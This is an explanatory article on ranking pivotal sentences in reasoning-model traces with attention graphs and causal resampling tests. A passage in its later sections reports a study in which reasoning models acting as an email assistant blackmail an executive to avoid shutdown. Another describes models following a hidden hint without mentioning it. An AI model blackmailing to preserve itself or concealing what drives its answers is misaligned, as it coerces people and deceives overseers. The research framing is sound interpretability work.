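# Finding pivotal reasoning steps with attention graphs

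## From a reasoning trace to a graph of sentences

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long stretch of working before its final answer. OpenAI's o series and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The working is called a reasoning trace, and each unit of it, usually a sentence, is a step. Some steps affect the answer far more than others. For example, a trace may contain dozens of routine calculations and one sentence that changes the method. Finding that sentence can help explain why the model answered as it did.

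*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of this kind, in which an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, for a total of 20. Then, in a single sentence of a trace that is mostly arithmetic, it proposed converting the number to decimal first. The calculation that followed gave 19, which is correct because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits.

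Attention offers one way to look for such sentences. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text as it writes, and anyone with access to the model can read the numbers this produces. In a sentence attention graph, each sentence is a node, and an edge joins every pair of sentences, weighted by the attention from the later one to the earlier one. The nodes can then be ranked, but experiments on the trace are needed to test whether a highly ranked sentence changed the outcome. Several of the choices described below for building the graph can also reorder the sentences, even if the ranking measure stays the same.

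### Attention inside the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bogdan and colleagues used twenty traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence.

For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the vector rather than overwrite it, a token's own content reaches later layers even where attention contributes little. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and these are the only parts of the model that move information between tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 heads.

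A head turns each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the key of every token $j$ that stands at or before $i$, and converts the results into weights. In the form that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives, with $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors, the weight is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

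The head then averages the value vectors, weighting each by its $\alpha_{ij}$, and the layer adds up the contributions of all its heads.

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators for token $i$, so the weights of one token always sum to 1. More weight on one sentence therefore means less on the others, and a head must still distribute its full weight when no token is relevant to its function. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, saw this in BERT, an earlier language model with twelve layers. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention fell on a separator token that carries no content, and they suggested that heads attend to it when their function does not apply.

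The sum also stops at $i$ because attention is causal, meaning that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes an attention map as a matrix of one head's weights, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it attends to. Under causal attention, only the lower left triangle of this matrix has entries. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1.

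### Cutting the trace into steps

Bogdan and colleagues use sentences as nodes because they consider a sentence more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. Sentences still vary widely in how much reasoning they contain. In the trace about 66666, "Hmm, let's see" is one node, and so is a sentence that works out the second, third and fourth powers of 16.

Other researchers split traces at the blank lines that reasoning models tend to leave between thoughts. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, object that on advanced mathematics or code this produces an unwieldy number of fragments, many of them too short to make sense alone. They have a language model generate several ways of merging neighbouring fragments into larger steps, and keep the one with the best combined score for coherence within steps, contrast between adjacent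 steps and regular length. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use a method that needs less computation. They also start from blank lines, then count which opening words recur most often across a large collection of traces and use those words to redraw the boundaries.

Small errors in splitting a trace into sentences seem to do little harm. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, split traces at sentence-ending punctuation and line breaks, filter out bare numbers and table rules, and found by hand inspection of 100 traces that 99% of the boundaries were right. They then deliberately misplaced the boundaries and measured the effect on StepFlow, their method for adjusting a model's internal flow of information at each step while it runs. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,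 shifting the boundaries by three tokens lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points in any of three models. Placing them at random lowered it by between 2.0 and 3.8 points, which was most of StepFlow's gain over the unmodified model. A ranking of single sentences could well be more sensitive to such errors, because a misplaced boundary assigns one node's tokens to its neighbour.

### Extracting the weights, and what that costs

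The trace already exists when the analysis begins, so one pass of the model over the question, the trace and the answer recovers the attention weights of every head at every position. Later text cannot change the weights at earlier positions. For Bogdan and colleagues, the main appeal of attention scores is that they need no further runs of the model, whereas causal tests do.

Memory is the harder constraint. For a trace of 4,208 tokens, the full attention matrix of one head has 17.7 million entries, and the matrices of 1,920 heads have 34 billion. At two bytes per entry, they take up 68 gigabytes, half of it for the empty upper triangle. Memory grows with the square of the trace's length, so a trace of 16,384 tokens would take about a terabyte. Clark and colleagues kept memory manageable in one experiment by cutting documents to 128 tokens, but that doesn't work when studying the long text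 itself.

The analyst can save memory by processing the model one layer at a time, pooling each head's matrix by sentence and then discarding the token weights. A layer of 40 heads needs about 1.4 gigabytes at this length, and the pooled matrices of all 1,920 heads together need about 80 megabytes. Fast implementations of attention never store the whole matrix, so the analyst has to either run a slower one or spend time recomputing the weights from the queries and keys.

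Most of this overhead disappears if only the answer's attention matters. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) reads only the attention weights of the answer's last token, which gives one row instead of a matrix. It still describes the repeated computation as a real overhead on every new trace, and uses the scores only to train a lighter filter. A single row also doesn't show how the steps attend to one another, so it gives a list of scores but no graph.

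### Pooling tokens into sentences

Call the later sentence, the one that attends, the reader, and the earlier sentence that it attends to the source. If the reader has the tokens $R$ and the source the tokens $S$, there are $|R| \times |S|$ token weights between them, and the graph needs one number. Mean pooling averages them all:

$$W_{\text{mean}}(R,S) = \frac{1}{|R|\,|S|} \sum_{t \in R} \sum_{k \in S} \alpha_{tk}$$

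Sum pooling adds up the weights over the source's tokens and averages only over the reader's:

$$W_{\text{sum}}(R,S) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t \in R} \sum_{k \in S} \alpha_{tk}$$

In 2019, Clark and colleagues used the sum form to recombine words that BERT's vocabulary had split into several tokens, because it keeps each row's total at 1. Bogdan and colleagues use the mean for sentences. Xu and colleagues do too, but they first multiply each attention weight by a gradient, which measures how much the model's error at that point would change if the weight changed.

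The two results differ by a factor of $|S|$, the length of the source in tokens, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose 0.4 of a reader's attention goes to a source sentence of 40 tokens and 0.2 goes to one of 5 tokens. Sum pooling scores the long sentence twice as high as the short one. Mean pooling gives them 0.01 and 0.04, so the short sentence scores four times as high.

Whether the sum or the mean is better depends on what the score should measure. The sum is the share of the reader's attention that goes to the whole source sentence, so long sentences score higher simply because they have more tokens. The mean describes a typical token in the source. It corrects for length, but it also lowers the score of a sentence in which one number matters and thirty other tokens do not. Xu and colleagues accept that loss of detail in order to suppress noise from single tokens.

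Pooled attention carries some signal about which steps are useful. Fang and colleagues took traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and labelled each step as informative, repetitive or irrelevant. They then summed the attention that the last answer token gave to each step. Informative steps received 0.0065 on average, repetitive ones 0.0033 and irrelevant ones 0.0021. These are averages over many traces, and Fang and colleagues warn that scores within a single trace vary with its length and structure. Part of the gap could also come from step length, since the score is a sum and informative steps may be longer. The labels are also judgements about the text, which are weaker evidence of a step's usefulness than testing what happens when the step is removed.

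### Choosing heads and layers

Pooling produces one sentence matrix per head, 1,920 in total. The simplest way to combine them is to average them. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) averages over all layers and heads when it weights steps by the attention they get from the answer. An average weights every head equally, though most heads may have nothing to do with long-range reasoning. If one head gave 0.9 of its attention to a planning sentence and the others gave it none, the average would be about 0.0005, far below the 0.01 that each of 100 earlier sentences would get if attention were spread evenly.

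*Follow-up Attention* (2022), which compares how programmers and neural models look at code, tries the maximum over heads and layers as an alternative. The maximum keeps a strong signal that appears in only one head, but it also keeps the oddities of individual heads.

A third approach is to select heads. Bogdan and colleagues keep the receiver heads, which concentrate on a few earlier sentences. *ATTNPO* (2026) looks for heads that focus on essential steps while the model writes its final solution. It has three language models label each step in a set of traces as essential or redundant, discards the steps on which they disagree, and then computes, for every head, the average attention that a step's tokens receive from the solution. Selecting heads makes the graph sharper, but it also builds an assumption about which sentences matter into the graph. Heads picked because they agree with certain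 labels will produce rankings that agree with those labels, so the agreement is not evidence that the rankings are right.

Findings on which layers to use do not fully agree. *FROST* (2026) shows a trace by Phi-4-Reasoning for one grade-school problem, in which attention is fairly even across tokens in the shallow layers and concentrates on particular tokens in the deeper ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and found that the heads through which the answer follows the reasoning are mostly in the middle layers. The two studies examined different models and different questions, so neither result establishes which layers to use for another model.

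Graphs of the same trace can also look quite different depending on which layers they come from, and an average over all layers can hide those differences. Xu and colleagues averaged their gradient-weighted maps separately over the bottom quarter and the top quarter of the layers. In the bottom quarter, traces that ended in a wrong answer showed influence concentrated around the current step and its neighbours, while correct traces kept a visible link to the question. In the top quarter, the link from the final summary back to the earlier thinking weakened in all traces, but faster in those with wrong answers.

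### Near neighbours and normalisation

Sentences attend heavily to whatever came just before them. Bogdan and colleagues want to find distant connections, so they count only pairs of sentences at least four apart. (Their appendices describe the rule slightly differently, as leaving out the four nearest sentences, which would make the minimum distance five.) Without this filter, the graph would show little more than the order of the text, but the filter may also remove real dependencies. In *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a write-up of a five-day course project on legal reasoning, blocking attention to one sentence at a time showed dependencies mainly between adjacent sentences. If a computation depends on the line above it, the filtered graph omits that dependency. This makes the filter useful for finding sentences that distant later sentences attend to, but a poor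 choice for mapping the argument.

The builder may remove attention between neighbouring sentences, attention among the tokens of one sentence, and attention to the prompt's instructions or to the first few tokens of a text, which often attract a great deal of attention whatever they contain. After any of these removals, the rows no longer sum to 1. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which uses attention to decide how much each token should count in training, corrects this by dividing each remaining weight by the sum of those that remain. To offset the high attention on the first few tokens of a response, it then resets them to the average weight and rescales the rest so that the total is 1 again.

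Dividing each row by its sum makes sentences comparable but hides how much attention each one gives to earlier sentences. Suppose one sentence gives 0.9 of its attention to earlier sentences, while another gives them 0.05 and the rest to itself. After normalisation, each gives them a total of 1, so both have equal weight in the ranking. Without normalisation, the second hardly counts. Mean-pooled matrices need a step like this before any method that treats a row as a set of probabilities, but sum-pooled matrices need it only if some attention has been left out.

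The zeros above the diagonal need separate treatment because they mark sentences that did not exist yet, rather than sentences that were available but received no attention. *Follow-up Attention* excludes these zeros when it averages a column, so that recent tokens do not get a lower average just because few tokens follow them.

### Reading the matrix as a graph

The remaining matrix has a row for every reader, a column for every source and nothing on or above the diagonal. It defines a directed graph in which each edge connects a reader and a source. The graph is acyclic because every reader comes later in the text than its sources, so no path can return to its start. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, a directed acyclic graph fits reasoning in general because a tree cannot show two lines of thought merging into one conclusion, and an unrestricted graph loses the order of the steps.

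An attention graph is also complete before any filtering: every sentence has an edge to every earlier one, because the exponential in the formula is never zero. A trace of 144 sentences therefore has 10,296 edges. Only the weights carry information, unless the builder sets a threshold and deletes the weak edges. The sparse graphs that Bogdan and colleagues publish in their online viewer look similar, but their links come from regenerating parts of the trace, not from attention.

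People often confuse the direction of the edges. An attention edge points from a sentence back to an earlier one it attends to, while any influence runs forward from the earlier sentence to the later one. Transposing the weight matrix reverses the arrows and keeps the weights, which turns one graph into the other. For example, an attention edge from S2 to S1 with weight 0.7 becomes an influence edge from S1 to S2 with the same weight.

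Graphs can also come from the text alone. Xiong and colleagues use a language model to classify whether one step supports or contradicts another, and Zhang, Li and colleagues use one to choose each step's parents. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives every dependency a type and a strength. The edges in these graphs describe the written argument and may not match what the model attended to. In *Topology of Reasoning* (2025), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues instead use hidden states, the model's internal vectors. They average these vectors over each step, group the averages into 200 clusters, and connect the clusters in the order they appear in the trace. Many steps can therefore share a node, and the graph can contain cycles.

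### A toy trace

A four-sentence trace can show how the measures behave. The question Q is "What is 15% of 80?" The plan S1 is to turn the percentage into a decimal and multiply. The computation S2 is 0.15 × 80 = 12. S3 is an aside that people do such sums when they tip. S4 is a check: 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, which makes 12. The answer A is 12. The weights below are invented. They represent sum-pooled attention from one head, excluding each sentence's attention to itself and normalised so that each row sums to 1.

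| Reader | Q | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (plan) | 1.0 | | | | |
| S2 (computation) | 0.3 | 0.7 | | | |
| S3 (aside) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| S4 (check) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | |
| A (answer) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

Blank cells are pairs that causal attention rules out. The single 0 is a weight too small to show. The graph includes pairs at any distance, because a minimum distance of four sentences would leave only three edges (S4 to Q, A to Q and A to S1), each with a weight of 0.1.

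S4, the check, gives half of its attention to the aside just before it but makes no use of it, and the answer then ignores the aside. The answer, A, gives only 0.1 of its attention to the plan, S1, so the plan would rank near the bottom of a list of what the answer attends to. But A gives 0.5 to S2, and S2 gives 0.7 to S1, so the plan may have influenced the answer through S2.

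## What it means for a step to matter

In the toy trace, the answer gave little attention to the plan, although the plan may have shaped it through the computation in between. To test whether a step shaped the answer, an experimenter changes the step and compares the resulting answers. If the text between the step and the answer stays fixed, the comparison measures the step's direct effect. If the model can rewrite that text, it measures the total effect, which also includes the step's influence through the text. Researchers also differ in how they change the step and compare the answers, so a sentence that is decisive on one measure can be irrelevant on another.

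### Forcing an early answer

The cheapest test stops the trace and demands an answer. Bogdan and colleagues cut each trace after a given sentence, appended "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box, and collected 100 answers. Doing the same just before the sentence gives a second set. The sentence's forced-answer importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which for distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible answers $a$ is

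$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the distributions match, and it grows as answers that are common under $P$ become rare under $Q$.

This test's weakness is that the model has no chance to act on the sentence. If a good plan still has thirty lines of arithmetic to follow, adding the plan may not change the forced answer. The line of arithmetic where the answer becomes visible then gets the score, even if the plan made that line almost inevitable.

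### Writing the rest of the trace again

To resample a reasoning trace, the experimenter keeps it up to some point and has the model write the rest again many times. Each new continuation is a rollout. For a sentence $S_i$, Bogdan and colleagues compare 100 rollouts that start just after $S_i$ with 100 that start just before it, where the model writes some other sentence $T_i$ in its place. They call the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers the resampling importance of $S_i$.

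They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and picked ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On a problem that the model always or never solves, no sentence could change the success rate much. They also left out the part of each trace after the point where more than 98% of rollouts give the same answer. The results therefore describe the parts of traces where the outcome was still open.

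Measuring importance with rollouts takes a lot of compute. The rollouts that start after one sentence also serve as those that start before the next, but a trace of 144 sentences still needs about 14,400 of them. If the average rollout is half as long as a full trace, that comes to some 30 million tokens. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* describes such measures as taking too much compute to use at scale.

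Resampling also has a problem of its own. If the context nearly dictates the next sentence, most replacements will repeat it in other words, and comparing a sentence with its own paraphrases says little about whether it was needed. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the rollouts in which the replacement differs in meaning, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$. With $A_{S_i}$ for the final answer when the sentence is kept and $A'_{S_i}$ for the answer when it is replaced, the counterfactual importance is

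$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

A small language model converts each sentence to a vector, and a replacement counts as different in meaning if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original's is below 0.8. This threshold is the median over all pairs of original and replacement in the data, so about half of all replacements count as different.

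This filter is rough for arithmetic because two calculations that differ in a single digit can have very similar vectors but lead to different answers. The filter would discard such a pair as a paraphrase, so it may understate the importance of calculations. The filter also leaves few rollouts to work with where the context determines the sentence, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements.

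The same rollouts show how one sentence affects a later one. The score is the probability that the later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears when the earlier sentence is kept, minus the probability when a different one replaces it. One trace deals with how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model's remark that the difference seemed large raised by 0.32 the probability of a later sentence proposing to go through the steps again. An earlier sentence that summed up the 4s lowered the probability of one later recheck by 0.22. These are total effects, so they may include influence that passes through the sentences in between.

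### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight kinds. Calculations made up 32.7%, recalled facts 20.1%, plans 15.5% and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking ("Wait, ..."), 14.0%. Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, but plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern on the same problems.

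Both rankings can be right because they measure different things. Forced answers show when the information needed for the answer appears, which is mostly during calculations. Counterfactual importance shows where the trace could have gone another way. Once the trace contains a plan to convert 66666 from base 16 to decimal, the model will almost certainly multiply 6 by 65,536 at some point, so that multiplication is necessary for the result but has little counterfactual importance.

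### Sentence 13

The trace about 66666 shows the difference. Bogdan and colleagues number its sentences from 0. The model gives its first answer, 20, in sentence 8 and repeats it in sentence 11 after a brief expression of doubt. In sentence 12, it proposes checking the answer, either by converting the number or by looking for a leading zero. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal.

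The share of rollouts that end in the correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Most rollouts that continued from sentence 12 still ended in a wrong answer, even though that sentence looks pivotal to a human reader because it identifies the model's mistake.

Forced answering, which makes the model answer after each sentence, misses the turn at sentence 13. At that point the model has calculated nothing new, and the only answer in the text is 20. It reaches the decimal value, 419,430, in sentence 32. In sentences 37 to 41 it places this value between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and concludes that the number has 19 bits. The forced answers can only reveal the change somewhere in these later sentences.

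Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote when they resampled sentence 13. Three led to a wrong answer, including one that began converting digit by digit and wrote the first 6 as 0110, keeping the leading zero. The other two led to the correct answer, but one of them proposed converting to decimal first, which restates the original plan. Without the filter for meaning, its success would count as evidence that sentence 13 was not needed.

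### Advantage

KL divergence doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt, so a sentence that ruins a solution can score as high as one that rescues it. It also responds to shifts among wrong answers. Suppose that before a step, 50% of rollouts give the right answer, 40% give one wrong answer and 10% give another, and that after the step the percentages for the two wrong answers are swapped. The divergence is 0.42, even though the chance of a right answer is still 50%.

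Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make this objection and propose a step's advantage instead, a quantity from reinforcement learning. With $s$ for the text so far, $a$ for the step, and $r$ for a reward of 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails,

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid s]$$

A step's importance is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it. Success can mean reaching the correct answer, or reaching the same answer as the original trace, right or wrong. Du and colleagues mostly use the second definition because it concerns what the model did.

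Advantage has a blind spot that counterfactual importance was designed to avoid. Let $p$ be the probability that the model, left to itself, writes a step with the same meaning at this point. Let $q$ be the success rate when it does and $u$ the success rate when it writes something else. The success rate before the step is then $pq + (1-p)u$, and subtracting this from $q$ gives

$$A = (1-p)(q-u)$$

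The advantage is thus the step's effect multiplied by the chance that the model would have written something different. If $q$ is 0.9, $u$ is 0.3 and $p$ is 0.95, the effect is 0.6, but the advantage is only 0.03. Du and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Working out a subexpression is necessary, but has zero advantage because the model was going to do it anyway. Counterfactual importance is meant to measure the difference between $q$ and $u$, but here only about five of 100 rollouts would contain a different step, and an estimate of $u$ from five rollouts has a standard error of about 0.2.

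Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and generated ten responses per problem with small Qwen3 models. They split the responses into steps at blank lines and ran 50 rollouts from every step. With 50 rollouts each, the difference between two success rates near one half has a standard error of 0.1, so single steps are hard to judge. They therefore look for lasting shifts in the success rate, which lets them pool neighbouring steps. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that its advantage is above 0.1 or below -0.1.

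Few steps are consequential. With thinking mode off, 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential on five of the benchmarks and 2.3% on the sixth, and the rate was lower still with thinking mode on. The kinds of step only partly match those that Bogdan and colleagues found. Expressions of uncertainty were again often consequential in correct responses, but with thinking mode on, so were calculations. In incorrect responses, the step that states the final answer ranked highest, whereas it had the lowest counterfactual importance in Bogdan and colleagues' data. The two studies used different models, step lengths and measures, so it is hard to say which of these explains the differences in results. The finding that plans matter more than calculations is best treated as specific to counterfactual importance in two distilled models on ten problems.

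### Traces without a pivotal step

A ranking always puts some sentence at the top, even in traces where no sentence had much effect. Such traces are common on easy problems. In Du and colleagues' data, almost all responses to the hard AIME competition problems had at least one consequential step, but a smaller share of responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, did. A correct final answer was already more likely than not at the first step in 24% of responses, and switching on thinking mode raised that share to 61%. The gain in accuracy came mainly from these responses rather than from traces that recovered midway.

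Prompts can have a similar effect. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories of everyday conflicts and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of responses had at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a hint favouring one verdict, 15% did, because the hint had largely fixed the answer before the reasoning began.

Influence can also be spread over many steps. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first few sentences of the trace, and had the model finish it 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they inserted more of the trace, usually with a gradual increase. No single sentence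 in such a trace would stand out on any of these measures, though together the sentences lead the model to the wrong answer.

### Ideas that come back

After a sentence is replaced, its idea can still appear later in the trace. If the model writes something else in place of sentence 13, it may still introduce the conversion to decimal five sentences later. Counterfactual importance would then be low even if the idea was indispensable, because the filter checks only the sentence that directly replaces the original.

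Macar and colleagues deal with this by intervening repeatedly. Whenever a sentence with similar content reappears further down, they resample again, and they count how many interventions it takes before the content stays away. They call this number the sentence's resilience. The rollouts that remain give a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i : T_j \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

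They tested it on a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant, learns it is about to be shut down, and discovers the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for all kinds of sentences. On the stricter measure, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out, while sentences about the model's own survival scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 and disappeared after one to four interventions.

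The stricter measure changes the ranking, so a graph score could agree with one version of counterfactual importance and disagree with the other. It also introduces a selection effect, because rollouts in which an idea never comes back may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter or taking another approach from the start. The measure attributes the whole difference in outcomes to the missing idea.

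### Deleting a step or changing its numbers

Deletion is a simpler method, in which the experimenter cuts a sentence $s$ from the text and measures how much less probable the answer $y$ becomes. The effect is $P(y \mid C, s) - P(y \mid C)$, where $C$ is the sentences before $s$. Attention suppression is similar, but it leaves the sentence in the text and stops later tokens from attending to it. Deletion can leave text that no model would write, and any later text left in place may still contain the deleted sentence's result.

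Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, mostly change numbers instead. They add a random offset between −3 and 3 to the numbers in a sentence, which keeps its length and wording, and delete the sentence only if it has no numbers. They do this once with the preceding sentences intact ($C$) and once with the numbers in those sentences altered too ($C'$). Each time, they stop the trace after the sentence and measure the probability of $y^*$, the answer the model gives after its full trace. With $s'$ for the altered sentence, the two effects are

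$$N = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')$$

$$F = P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')$$

$N$ measures whether the sentence is necessary when the earlier text is intact, and $F$ measures whether it is sufficient to restore the answer when the earlier text is wrong. The True-Thinking Score is the average of $|N|$ and $|F|$. Zhao and colleagues call sentences with a score of 0.005 or less decorative.

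By this standard, much reasoning is decorative. In a 2026 revision covering eleven models, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's sentences on MATH were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative sentences were calculations, and some were checks of earlier work. High scores were rare. In an older 7-billion-parameter model, only 6.4% of sentences on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

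Zhao and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring half of the sentences and had Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from what was left. Its accuracy mostly held up, but it fell quickly when they removed high-scoring sentences instead. They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its reasoning shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488 (they mistakenly call this a 66% reduction). *Reasoning Models Know What’s Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* also distinguishes crucial steps from removable ones.

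"Decorative" is too strong a word for what the score measures. Because Zhao and colleagues read off the answer right after the sentence, their score has the same blind spot as forced answering. Sentence 13 of the base-16 trace would very probably count as decorative, since the model is not yet inclined to answer 19 whether or not the sentence is altered. The removal experiment shows only that the model can do without those sentences once the rest of the trace exists. The model may still have needed them to write the rest.

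Another problem with altering text is that a model may ignore or correct a line it would not have written itself. Macar and colleagues compared handwritten insertions with sentences the model had produced at the same point in the trace. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no effect on the text that followed, against 11.4% of the model's own, and the model's own sentences changed the rate of blackmail much more. In mathematics, the model's own sentences had only a slightly larger effect on average, and 32.3% of them had no effect, against 9.2% of the handwritten ones. Changing numbers in a mathematics problem may therefore be a fairer test than inserting a handwritten doubt into a moral dilemma.

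### Used but replaceable

A step can contribute to an answer even if removing it makes no difference. In the toy trace about 15% of 80, the computation S2 and the check S4 both give 12. If the model draws on both, altering one still leaves the other to supply the answer. Suppose the probability of answering 12 is 0.99 with both intact and 0.98 with the check altered. The check's necessity is then 0.01, so measuring necessity alone would miss its contribution. Now suppose the computation is altered, and the probability is 0.80 with the check intact and 0.10 with the check altered too. The check's sufficiency is 0.70, and its True-Thinking Score is 0.355.

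The base-16 trace contains the same kind of duplication. After identifying a conflict between 19 and its earlier 20, the model repeats the whole conversion in sentences 50 to 58 and gets 419,430 again. Either version can then support the conclusion. Later sentences may attend to one or both, and a graph would show those edges correctly, but changing only one version might not change the answer. A high attention score with a low causal score can therefore mean either that the attention had no effect or that the model used a replaceable step.

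Other low scores seem to reflect text that contributes nothing to the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the correct answer in the internal states of nine models and compared it with when the trace stated that answer. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal probability hardly changed while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. That share depends on how they define the category, but when they replaced the text of such steps, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

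### Judging importance from the text

The wording of a step doesn't show how much it matters, which is why rollouts or attention weights are needed. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem, where the model suspects an error in the problem setup and later suspects one in the coordinates of a point. The two steps read alike, but the first leaves the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second raises it from about 52% to about 94% because it uncovers a wrong sign.

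To test this at scale, they had language models rate the advantage of every step from its text, and scored the ratings by how well they ranked consequential steps above the rest. The labels come from a limited number of rollouts, so even a perfect judge could not score perfectly. They therefore estimated a ceiling by using one half of the rollouts to predict the labels from the other half. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance, but the ceiling was nine times its score on the main benchmarks and six times its score on a sixth benchmark.

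Models fine-tuned for the task did better, reaching about half the ceiling on responses that ended in a wrong answer but only 10% to 20% of it on correct ones. Du and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may be spurious, since wrong responses often have a consequential step at the end, where it is easy to guess. The labels that language models assign to steps are therefore a poor substitute for causal tests, though several of the attention studies use them to choose heads or check scores.

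The causal tests do not always identify the same steps. In the course project on legal reasoning, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, different measures of importance picked out largely different sentences, but the project used different models for different measures, which limits the comparison. An attention score that matches one measure may therefore not match another, so anyone who claims that the score finds important steps needs to say which measure it was checked against.

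## Scores that count the attention a sentence receives

The simplest way to rank the nodes of a sentence attention graph is to add up the attention that each sentence receives from later ones. Graph theorists call this total the weighted in-degree of a node. With $W_{ij}$ for the weight of the edge from reader $i$ to source $j$, it is

$$D_j = \sum_{i > j} W_{ij}$$

This score is the sum of one column of the matrix. In the toy trace about 15% of 80, the plan S1 receives 0.7 from the computation, 0.3 from the aside, 0.2 from the check and 0.1 from the answer, for a total of 1.3.

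| Step | Total received | Number of readers | Mean received | Received from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (plan) | 1.3 | 4 | 0.325 | 0.1 |
| S2 (computation) | 0.9 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.5 |
| S3 (aside) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.250 | 0 |
| S4 (check) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.3 |

The plan now ranks first among the steps, up from third when ranked by the answer's attention alone, because in-degree also counts the 0.7 it receives from the computation. But in-degree ranks the aside too high. The aside gets all of its 0.5 from the check, which doesn't use it, yet it ranks above the check, which gets its 0.3 from the answer. This happens because in-degree counts attention from every sentence equally, however little that sentence contributes to the outcome.

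The total is also higher for early sentences, because more sentences come after them. Dividing it by the number of later sentences gives the mean, which ranks the check above the aside and gives the plan and the computation nearly equal scores. Most of the scores below use such a mean, though it does not fully remove the effect of position.

### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues compute the score only from heads whose attention to distant sentences is unusually concentrated, because averaging over all 1,920 heads would obscure the few selective ones. They choose these heads without labels.

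They start from each head's mean-pooled matrix. In a trace of $n$ sentences, the score of sentence $j$ for head $h$ is the average of its column below the diagonal, counting only readers at least four sentences later:

$$v_j^{(h)} = \frac{1}{n-j-3} \sum_{i=j+4}^{n} W_{ij}^{(h)}$$

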